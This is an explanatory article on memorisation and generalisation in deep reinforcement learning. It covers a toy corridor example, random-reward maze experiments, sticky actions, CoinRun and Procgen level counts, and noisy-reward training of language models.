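# Memorisation and generalisation in deep reinforcement learning, and the role of network capacity

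## What it means for an agent to memorise, and what network capacity means

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The network acts and receives a numerical score for what happened, rather than being shown the right decision. A learning rule then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Atari games and Go, control robots and solve mathematics problems in text.

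A network can reach a high training score by storing what to do in each situation it met, or by learning features of those situations that also predict good actions elsewhere. The difference shows only when the network is tested on new situations. Which outcome occurs depends on the number of distinct situations in training, the learning rule, the reward, and the network itself, usually described in terms of its "capacity". People use that word in several senses, which causes much confusion.

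### Agents, rewards and two learning rules

The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a screen image, which may show only part of the environment's state. It picks an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward* (a single number) and the next observation. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1. The agent's *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action for a given observation; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. A *value function*, V, predicts the return from a given state if the agent follows its policy.

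*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* trains the value function. Suppose the agent moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and receives reward $r_{t+1}$. The simplest update, which appears in Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Here α is a step size, and $r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is the *target*, the number the estimate moves towards. The target includes the network's own estimate for the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. Q-learning, a common variant, learns a value for every action in every state, and the agent then takes the action with the highest value.

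*Policy-gradient* methods skip the detour through values and change the policy directly. They move the network's weights θ in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

which is the gradient of the objective in Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. The term $\hat{A}_t$, the advantage, estimates how much better the action $a_t$ is than the policy's average from that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

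### Levels and the generalisation gap

Much of the field's early work scored agents on exactly the game they had trained on, a habit that Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast with the separate test sets of supervised learning. To do better, one needs many versions of the same game. A *level* is one fixed instance of an environment, usually one that a program generates from a numbered random seed. In Procgen, a suite of video games for this kind of test, the seed settles everything about a level, and the standard protocol trains the agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range of seeds. *Held-out levels* come from the same generator, but the agent never trains on them. The *generalisation gap* is then

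$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \text{average return on training levels} - \text{average return on held-out levels}$$

A small generalisation gap can be misleading because, as Kirk and colleagues note, a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it is equally bad everywhere. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measures a *random floor*, the return of a uniformly random policy on the same levels under the same evaluation. In the Procgen game heist, after 8 million steps of training, agents averaged 2.88 on held-out levels and the random policy averaged 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for 25 million steps raised the agents' return on the training levels to 6.94, against a floor of 3.54, but did not improve their return on held-out levels. The agents had learned a good deal about their 200 training levels but, as far as the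 returns can show, nothing that helped them on other levels.

### A corridor with coloured walls

A toy game set in a corridor of ten squares shows the two kinds of success. The agent starts on square 1 and earns a reward of 1 for reaching square 10. One square between 2 and 9 holds a pit, and landing in it ends the episode with no reward. The agent can walk one square or jump two, and it sees the whole corridor at every step. Each level has its own wall colour and pit position, and there are three training levels.

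| Wall colour | Pit on square | A list of actions that reaches the end |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | walk twice, jump, walk five times |
| Blue | 6 | walk four times, jump, walk three times |
| Green | 8 | walk six times, jump, walk once |

The colour policy looks up the wall colour and follows the list in the table. The obstacle policy has a single rule: jump if the pit is on the next square, otherwise walk. Both take exactly the same actions on the three training levels and earn a perfect return of 1, so further testing on those levels cannot distinguish them.

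In a new orange level, the pit is on square 5. Under the obstacle policy, the agent walks three times, jumps, and walks to the end. The colour policy has no list for orange, but a neural network always outputs something, so we can assume it outputs the list for the known colour closest to orange. If that colour is red, the agent jumps from square 3 and lands in the pit. If it is blue or green, the agent walks into the pit.

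Each stored list clears exactly one of the eight possible pits. The colour policy therefore scores 1 in training but averages 1/8 over many new levels with randomly placed pits, a generalisation gap of 0.875. The obstacle policy has a gap of 0. A policy that flips a coin between walking and jumping has learned nothing, but it scores about 0.35 on both training and new levels (counting a jump from square 9 as reaching the end). Its gap is therefore also close to 0, and it does better than the colour policy on new levels.

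*Memorisation* here means success that depends on information specific to the training levels and does not carry over to new ones. The distance to the pit is a *transferable feature*, a property of the observation that predicts good actions on both training and new levels. The learning rules above contain no term that favours transferable features over level-specific information. When a well-timed jump leads to reward on the red level, the policy gradient makes jumping more likely given everything in that observation, including the red walls.

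Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, built a task very similar to this corridor. A grey rectangle has to jump over a white one, and only one take-off distance works. Changing the floor height and the obstacle's position gives 1,271 tasks. Agents trained on 6 of these solved all 6, but only 36 of the other 1,265. The paper describes the same two solutions: work out the distance to the obstacle, or recognise the task and remember where to jump. When the researchers placed the game screen at a random position inside a larger black screen, which makes remembered positions useless, agents solved up to 1,263 of the new tasks. The network was the same apart from its input size, so the original agents did not fail because their network was unable to represent the general rule.

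In richer games, an agent can score higher by memorising levels than by learning the general rule. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to speed-running, where a player who knows a level by heart takes a running jump, knowing the landing spot is safe. Someone new to the level would have to be more careful. They prove that a policy that ignores which level it is on can be sub-optimal on a finite training set. Their experiments used CoinRun, a platform game with a maximum return of 10. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels scored lower on the training set, at 9.14, but higher on new levels, at 9.05.

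### What is different from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a network fits a fixed set of examples, each paired with its right answer. Memorisation happens in both supervised and reinforcement learning, but under different conditions, and Bista (2026) describes many of the differences in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent's behaviour determines what data it sees. An agent that keeps falling into the pit on square 4 never sees the corridor from square 7, so it has no data on what to do there. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes the agent's own policy as part of its environment, whereas a supervised learner faces a fixed distribution of data.

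Its targets also change as it learns. If the corridor values are kept in a table and all start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent finishes the red level several times, the TD target for square 8 is 0 on the first pass, 0.45 on the second and 0.675 on the third, and it keeps rising towards 0.9. The target rises because the estimate for square 9 rises, even though the corridor stays the same. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) describes training as a long sequence of such prediction problems, with a new one each time the agent finds a source of reward or revises its estimates.

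The reward may also be *sparse*, meaning that it is zero at almost every step and often arrives only once, at the end of an episode. In the corridor, the agent takes eight actions and then receives a 1 or a 0. Rewards can be even sparser when reinforcement learning is used to train language models. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pretraining, which computes an error for every token (a word or piece of a word), with reinforcement learning that gives one number, often just pass or fail, after a text that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

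Counting an agent's observations can overstate how much independent data it has, because a million distinct observations can all come from a single level. A million photographs in a supervised data set, by contrast, are usually close to a million separate draws from the world. Bertran and colleagues note that with a finite set of actions and a maximum episode length $T$, one level can produce up to $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ different trajectories, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. CoinRun has seven actions, and its episodes last 45 to 50 frames on average; 45 frames allow about $10^{38}$ different action sequences on one level. But all of these sequences share that level's layout. A million frames from the red corridor all show red walls and a pit on square 4, so they give only one example of how colours and pits go together.

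The same paper turns this into a bound. If n is the number of training levels, the expected difference between a policy's value on those levels and its value on the whole game is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{n} \times \text{MI}}$$

where C is the width of the range of possible values and MI, the mutual information, measures how much the policy depends on which levels happened to be in the training set. More levels tighten the bound, and so does a policy that carries less information about them. The number of frames appears nowhere in it.

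Two experiments show the effect of this shortage. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) used a version of the jumping game with 18 training tasks. Each successful run contains many frames in which the correct action is to move right but only one in which it is to jump, so the training set has only 18 examples of the crucial decision, when to jump. With two standard remedies for overfitting (dropout and a penalty on large weights), agents solved between 9% and 18% of the unseen tasks, depending on how the researchers chose the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues had an agent uncover a hidden handwritten digit one small window at a time and guess what it was, so each image produced many partly uncovered views. Even with 10,000 training images, a gap between training and test performance remained,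 and it was larger than for a baseline that saw the whole image. The extra views did not substitute for extra images, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the additional overfitting to them.

### Three things that go by the name of capacity

The colour policy's lists take up *storage capacity*, which is the amount of arbitrary information a network can hold, measured in bits or in the number of random levels it can fit. With eight possible pit squares, the colour policy needs 3 bits for each corridor level, so three levels take 9 bits and a thousand take 3,000, plus whatever it needs to tell the colours apart. The obstacle policy's rule stays the same size however many levels there are.

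Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training language models on random strings. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. They found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (adjustable weight). This figure is not universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with its own small models and got about 0.78. At that lower rate, a network with a million parameters could store the pits of about 260,000 corridors. Neither number was measured on an agent. The nearest equivalent for agents is to test how many levels with random rewards they can fit.

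*Target-fitting capacity* is how well a network, starting from its current weights, can fit new targets within a fixed training budget. Lyle and colleagues call a decline in this ability "capacity loss". They give the example of two networks of the same size that both output zero for every input, one because its final-layer weights are zero and the other because its hidden units are stuck at zero. Both compute the same function, but the network with zero final-layer weights will adapt to new targets far more easily.

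The *information supplied by reward* is a property of the training signal, not of the network. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit per episode, however long the episode is. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this argument to estimate that policy-gradient training supplies a roughly constant number of bits per episode, while supervised training supplies an amount that grows with the number of tokens.

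These quantities can change independently. Target-fitting capacity can collapse while storage capacity stays the same, because training changes the weights but not the number of parameters. A freshly initialised network can have plenty of target-fitting capacity and still receive no information from reward if its agent has never reached the end of the corridor. A designer can make the reward more informative without changing the network by rewarding the agent for every square it crosses.

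## How much an agent can memorise: mazes with random rewards

Image classifiers can learn labels that mean nothing. If researchers assign the labels of a training set at random, so that a photograph of a dog may carry the label "truck", a large enough network still learns to give every training picture its assigned label. No rule connects the pictures to the labels, so the network must have stored them. In 2018 it was unclear whether agents would do the same. Their networks were usually smaller, and they saw far more distinct observations, so there was some hope that memorisation would be less of a problem. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with mazes in which the rewards mean nothing. (The first author is Chiyuan Zhang. The hidden-digit experiment in the previous section was Amy Zhang's.)

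### The mazes and the agents

The mazes are grids seen from above, in three versions. BASIC is an empty room of 9 by 9 squares. BLOCKS is 13 by 13, with eight single-square obstacles, and TUNNEL is the same size, with internal walls that form corridors. Every maze contains two diamonds worth +1 each, a bomb and a thunderbolt worth −1 each, and a key worth +0.1 that ends the episode. Walking into a wall gives −0.01, and an agent that has not reached the key after 200 steps receives −1. The highest possible return is therefore 2.1, from collecting both diamonds and then the key. An untrained agent usually runs out of time and finishes with a negative return. The level's seed determines where everything lies, and the agent sees the whole grid at every step.

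The agents used A3C, an *actor-critic* method in which one network outputs both a policy and a value estimate, which is used to compute the advantage in the policy gradient. Four copies of the agent played training levels and updated a shared set of weights. A fifth used the same weights to play held-out levels but contributed no updates, so the researchers could track held-out return throughout about a billion training steps. For each condition, they ran 20 training jobs with different network designs and settings, and reported the few with the highest training return. Selecting by training return is appropriate for testing how much an agent can memorise, but it makes small differences between networks hard to interpret.

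With ordinary rewards, the best agents reached the maximum training return on all three kinds of maze, whether they had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training levels, but their returns on held-out levels varied greatly. Agents with only 10 training levels did badly on held-out levels of every kind of maze, and agents needed more training levels to do well on the harder mazes than on the easy ones.

### Flipping the rewards

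The random-reward test changes only the objects' rewards. For each object in a training level, the program flips the sign of the reward with probability p. It draws the flips from the level's seed, so an object's reward has the same sign every time the agent plays that level. The program redraws the signs if every object comes out negative, and it rescales the rewards so that the best possible return is again 2.1. The held-out levels keep their original rewards.

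At p = 0.5, each object's reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its appearance no longer predicts its value. An agent that cannot tell one level from another can do little better than ignore the diamonds and bombs and walk to the key, for a return near zero. An agent that scores well above zero on the training levels must therefore have stored something about individual levels. Setting p to 1 would not test memory, because it would only swap the good objects with the bad ones, which an agent could learn as an ordinary rule.

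The researchers ran the test with two kinds of network. In a *dense* network, every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. A *convolutional* network slides small filters across the grid, using the same weights at every position. They also tried convolutional networks with more layers and up to 512 filters per layer instead of 64. The table gives average returns on BASIC mazes for the best three agents of each kind.

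| Training levels | Random rewards (p = 0.5), training levels: dense | convolutional | larger convolutional | Ordinary rewards, held-out levels: dense | convolutional | larger convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

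With up to 1,000 training levels, the agents memorised almost everything. With 10,000, the dense and ordinary convolutional networks scored only 1.2 or 1.3, still far above zero, and the larger convolutional network scored 1.6. The shortfall was greater on TUNNEL mazes, but agents trained on 10,000 random levels still scored much better than an untrained agent. In the hidden-digit task, Amy Zhang and colleagues also needed a bigger network, an 18-layer image classifier, for their agent to perfectly memorise random labels for 10,000 images.

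The drop at 10,000 levels probably reflects a limit on how well A3C could get the information into the weights, rather than a lack of capacity in the networks. Five coin tosses per level come to about 50,000 bits in all. The smallest dense network in the study had roughly 350,000 weights, and could hold several times that much even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the lower of the two storage rates measured on language models. That rate may not apply to agents, however.

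On held-out levels, the agents with fully random rewards averaged between −0.9 and 0.1. This is unsurprising, since nothing they had memorised applied there. A memorising network's behaviour on new inputs depends largely on chance details of its training. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on new images.

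### Why the larger convolutional network did better at both

Of the two networks, the one that could memorise more also generalised better. The larger convolutional network fitted more levels with random rewards than the dense network did. With ordinary rewards, it also scored higher on new levels, at 2.0 compared with 1.6 after 1,000 training levels.

In the ordinary mazes, a diamond is worth +1 wherever it lies. This regularity is partly built into a convolutional network, because a filter that learns to respond to a diamond on one square also responds to a diamond on any other. A dense network has separate weights for a diamond on each of the 81 squares. With ten training levels, a given diamond appears on at most ten of those squares, however long the network trains. With 1,000 levels, it appears about 12 times on each square, and the dense network begins to catch up.

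The built-in regularity doesn't help when rewards are random, because a diamond's value then depends on the level, which the agent has to recognise from the whole layout. At 10,000 random levels, the dense networks scored only 0.1 higher than the ordinary convolutional ones, possibly because dense connections can combine information from distant squares directly. With three selected agents on each side, though, the gap could easily be noise. Adding layers and filters to the convolutional networks removed whatever disadvantage they had.

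A network's storage capacity limits what it can fit, but does not determine which solution training finds. In ordinary mazes, an agent that has learned the shared rule already earns the full reward of 2.1, so it would gain nothing by memorising individual levels. Zhang and colleagues describe this using *inductive bias*, the preference that a network design and learning rule have for some solutions over others. They argue that generalisation depends on how well that bias matches the task. They had no formal measure of the match, so the idea is more useful for explaining their results than for predicting new ones.

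### Why sticky actions and random starts missed the overfitting

Researchers who tested agents on the same game they were trained on often added randomness as a safeguard, because Atari games are deterministic in the standard emulator. The same button presses always produce the same game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, exploited this with an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a high-scoring sequence of button presses and replays it. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

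Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The Brute's average score in the game Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while that of a deep Q-network (a neural network trained by Q-learning) fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Another common safeguard was to start each episode from a different position.

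Zhang and colleagues first tried both methods during training to see whether they prevented memorisation. On BASIC mazes, agents still fitted the random rewards almost perfectly, although their held-out returns improved a little. The two methods together made large numbers of random BLOCKS levels harder to fit, but training returns hardly changed on TUNNEL mazes.

The researchers then trained agents without the added randomness and introduced it only when testing them on the training levels. On BASIC mazes, agents that failed on held-out levels kept high scores under sticky actions, random starts, or both. Under sticky actions, an agent trained on 10 levels performed nearly the same as one trained on 10,000, whatever the degree of stickiness.

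This is because the Brute and a neural network memorise differently. The Brute stores a list of actions, so one slip mistimes every action after it. A network stores something closer to a table that gives an action for each observation. In the red corridor of the previous section, the list "walk twice, jump, walk five times" fails if the agent starts on square 2, because the second step lands in the pit. An agent that has memorised "jump on square 3 when the walls are red" gets through from either start, even though it has learned nothing about pits in general.

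A sticky action usually leaves a maze agent one square from where it meant to be. Because its policy is partly random, the agent has probably visited that square during training and learned what to do there. In one example, an agent still earned the maximum return with a stickiness of 0.99. Sticky actions in that example repeat the action the agent *chose* one step earlier, which is usually still a good one in a maze.

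Random starts disturb an agent more than sticky actions do, and they sometimes reveal memorisation. One agent trained on 10 TUNNEL levels solved a training maze under sticky actions, but when it started elsewhere in the same maze, it stayed stuck in a corner until time ran out. A second agent, trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, had no such trouble. It had learned the transferable skill of finding its way around walls, and had memorised only which objects to collect on each level. A new starting square does not change what the objects are worth, so what it had memorised still applied. The same policy can evidently contain both memorised and general knowledge.

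Sticky actions catch agents that ignore the screen, as Machado and colleagues intended, but a good score under sticky actions is not evidence of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on separate held-out levels even when the environment is already noisy.

Later Atari results support the maze findings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on slightly altered games after they had trained for 200 million frames with the standard stickiness of 0.25. Most of the changes made the games easier, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game. IMPALA, a large-scale actor-critic system, was the least affected of the agents that play from raw pixels, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games. Human players improved on 13 of the 15. This test was harsher than the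 one in the mazes because it changed the games themselves instead of using held-out levels from the same generator, but sticky actions had not made the agents robust to small changes.

### When most of the rewards follow a rule

At p = 0.5 the rewards follow no rule, so an agent can score well only by memorising them. The test shows that an agent can store this much, but not that it will memorise when a simple rule would work.

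The results with ordinary rewards are better evidence on that question, but they are mixed. Convolutional agents could store 1,000 random levels nearly perfectly, yet after training on 1,000 ordinary levels they scored 2.0 on new ones, so the capacity to memorise did not stop them from learning the rule. After training on 10 ordinary levels with the same rule, they scored −0.1. The number of levels needed also depends heavily on the maze. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) still found a sizeable generalisation gap after 20,000 levels when the mazes were up to 25 squares wide and the agent saw only the 9 by 9 patch around it.

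At p = 0.2, an intermediate noise level, most diamonds are good and most bombs are bad, but one object in five breaks the rule. An agent that always followed the rule would lose points on the exceptions in training and score 2.1 on the held-out levels, which have no exceptions. With 1,000 training levels, convolutional agents scored 2.0 in training but only 1.1 on held-out levels. They had memorised the exceptions and followed the rule less reliably on the held-out levels. With 10,000 levels they memorised less, scoring 1.6 in training, and their held-out return rose to 1.5. The noise rate was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the larger number of levels.

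Amy Zhang and colleagues found a sharper version of this at about the same time. They divided the states of a control task into three regions and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for each seed. One task was Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An agent trained on a single seed learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, it learned the true reward, except when they randomised every region, which left no true signal to learn.

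They concluded that the network lacked the capacity to memorise 100 sets of random rewards. Another possible explanation is that the agent could not reliably tell which seed it was playing, and so could not use what it had memorised about that seed, however large its network. A Cartpole agent observes only the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, and in the middle of an episode it can hardly identify the seed from these four numbers. The maze agents could see the layout of their level at every step.

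### Fixed wrong answers in language models

The recent experiments most similar to the maze test train language models to solve problems by reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 training problems, replaced the correct answers to some of them with fixed wrong ones, and rewarded the model for giving those wrong answers. On mathematics, a Llama model's training reward rose almost identically with 0% or 90% wrong answers, but its test scores got worse once half the answers were wrong. Qwen models, which were pretrained on far more mathematics, kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong answers.

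The Llama result looks very much like the maze result, with the same training score but different performance on new problems. However, each wrong answer was the one the model gave most often before training, so the model could earn the reward by making an existing mistake more often, without having to store an arbitrary fact. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call this a "confirmation bias loop".

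Zhu and Kang also ran a more random test, in which the "correct" answers were arbitrary whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. After training, the model's accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before. Memorising is also harder to start in this setting. A maze agent has only five objects to try and learns that a bomb gives a reward by stepping on it, whereas a language model has to produce the right number out of a thousand before it receives any reward.

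They also found that at least 16% of the answers in an earlier data set were correct, although all were supposed to be wrong. Models that seemed to improve by training on pure noise had therefore been getting some real information. The maze test avoids this problem by using an independent coin toss for each object.

Some studies use "random reward" differently, to mean a fresh coin toss for every answer. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the reward carries no information about correctness, and the model can't memorise it because the same answer may earn 1 now and 0 later. Any improvement must come from abilities the model already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces one well-known case, a sudden rise in Qwen's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, to answers it had memorised before reinforcement learning began.

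Reinforcement learning can also make a model memorise arbitrary content when the rewards are correct. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six language models on factual questions, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The models often made false statements in their reasoning but still answered correctly, and the policy gradient then made the whole text more likely, including the false statements. In later multiple-choice tests, the models' tendency to pick those statements had risen by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements they had produced on questions outside the training set. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, and it was nearly as strong for statements the models had retracted later in the same reasoning as for those they had not.

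## How many training levels it takes before an agent generalises

In the corridor game, the colour policy's stored lists grow with every added level, while the obstacle policy's rule stays the same size. However, agents rarely run out of storage.

Lack of practice usually limits memorisation more than lack of network capacity does. An agent that trains for 100,000 episodes plays each level 10,000 times if there are 10 levels, but only 10 times if there are 10,000. It can improve what it learns about one particular level, such as one with a red corridor, only when it plays that level, so this learning slows down as the number of levels grows. The agent practises a rule that applies to every level, such as how to deal with pits, in every episode, however many levels there are.

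*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar race between memorisation and generalisation in transformers, the type of network behind language models. As the training data became more diverse, memorisation slowed, but the circuit that computed the general solution took about the same time to form. The timing may differ in reinforcement learning because these models, unlike agents, did not choose their own data.

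Held-out scores tend to rise gradually, partly because misleading coincidences disappear one at a time. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant screen details are each present or absent at random, and the agent must either jump or walk. With 5 training levels, about 31 of these details will, by chance, be present exactly when jumping is right. With 10 levels there will be about one, and with 20 almost certainly none. There are far more combinations of details, so ruling them out takes more levels.

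A game also requires many separate skills, some of which are rarely needed. A hazard that appears in one level in 200 will probably be missing from a set of 100 levels, but will appear in about 50 levels of a set of 10,000. An agent can therefore learn a general rule for common obstacles while still relying on memory for rare ones.

### CoinRun

The most detailed early measurements come from CoinRun, the platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced. The character starts at the far left of each level, with a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin, and the episode ends when the character collects it, dies or has taken 1,000 steps. The generator gives each level one of three difficulty settings, which affect its length and number of obstacles.

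The researchers trained nine agents with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Eight agents each trained on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth played a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels had less practice on each one. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new sets of levels. They tested both a three-layer convolutional network from early work on Atari games and the deeper convolutional network used in IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

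| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, held-out | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
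| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved about 67% of new levels. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent can often collect the coin without seeing the level. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with its observations blanked out on a significantly harder version of CoinRun, and it still collected the coin about half the time.

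Once the networks had more levels to learn from, the IMPALA network generalised better than the three-layer one. It did about as well on new levels after training on 1,000 levels as the three-layer network did after training on 8,000. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network as well as the game. A larger IMPALA network, with five blocks of layers instead of three and twice as many channels in each, did better still, but increasing the size further brought diminishing returns.

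The three-layer network's training score fell by about ten points as the number of levels rose to 8,000. It was probably memorising less of each level, and its general skill was not yet good enough to make up the difference.

### What helped when levels were scarce

With the training set fixed at 500 levels, the researchers tried several standard remedies for overfitting on the IMPALA network. Penalising large weights noticeably narrowed the generalisation gap. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, narrowed it less. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the current batch of data, significantly improved held-out performance. Augmentation, which covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours so that the agent could not depend on any one patch of the image, also helped. Combining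 the weight penalty, batch normalisation and augmentation was only slightly better than using one of them, perhaps because they address similar causes.

Adding randomness helped more than any of these. In one test, the researchers sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, they increased the *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that favours policies with more varied actions. Both changes improved held-out performance by a similar amount, although training was slower and the researchers doubled its length. They had little success combining either change with the other remedies.

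This result differs from the one in the mazes, where sticky actions during training did little to prevent memorisation. A memorised run through CoinRun may depend more on precise timing. When a random action spoils a jump, the agent has to cope with a situation it would not otherwise have met.

### When more levels raise the training score

Supervised learners usually fit their training data less well as the data set grows. The CoinRun researchers found that agents can do the opposite. In a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, several coins lie scattered across a larger level. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting all of them earns another 9. These are the average returns after 2 billion steps:

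| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As training levels are added, the training return first falls, because the agent gets less practice on each level and memorises it less well. The return then rises, because what the agent learns on one training level increasingly helps it on the others. By 6,400 levels the generalisation gap has almost gone, but the agent keeps improving on both training and test levels as more are added. The agents were still learning after 2 billion steps (with unlimited levels, the return levelled off at about 20 after 6 billion), so the table partly reflects how quickly each agent learned.

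Cobbe and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Procgen, their suite of 16 games, which includes platform games, mazes, a side-scrolling shooter and a game about crossing a busy road. A program generates each level's layout, artwork and the positions or timing of its objects. All the games use the same small colour images and the same 15 possible actions, so one network design can learn any of them. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Larger networks also generalised better. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels. A later section covers Keshari's questions about what a Procgen gap measures.

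In many of the games, training return rose with the number of levels once the training set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an "implicit curriculum". Randomly generated levels vary in difficulty, and an agent can find rewards on the easy ones early in training. The skills it learns on those levels then help it reach rewards on harder ones.

At the opposite extreme, they trained PPO agents on a single hard level in eight of the games, choosing levels where random actions almost never lead to a reward. The agents still had an average return of 0 after 200 million steps. An agent that never receives a reward cannot even memorise the solution, because it has not found one.

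In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one before moving on to the next, roughly as in an Atari game. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. An agent that advances through a fixed sequence of levels may therefore only be memorising them.

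### The right kind of level

The number of levels needed varies widely between tasks. In the random mazes of *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92% of those levels and 68% of new ones. Agents needed about 128,000 training levels to close the gap. Some continuous-control tasks, in which the agent applies forces to a simulated body, need fewer than ten. Levels in these tasks usually differ only in the starting position or the goal.

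Amy Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box placed at random. Its average return on new seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two and −53 after five. With 100 seeds it was only slightly better, at −50. Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that the agent must swing upwards, needed about 10 seeds to generalise. An agent balancing a pole on a cart overfitted when it received screen images, but not when it received the positions and speeds as four numbers.

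A small change to the throwing task made it much harder to generalise. The researchers put five boxes in random places and told the agent which one to aim for. Agents now overfitted even with 100 seeds. They had to learn which box each label referred to as well as how to throw, and there are far more ways to arrange five boxes than one.

Training levels may also be plentiful but of the wrong kind. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote level generators for four arcade-style games, trained agents on the generated levels, and tested them on five human-designed levels of each game. The generators could produce between about $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ different levels, depending on the difficulty, so the agents effectively never ran out of new ones.

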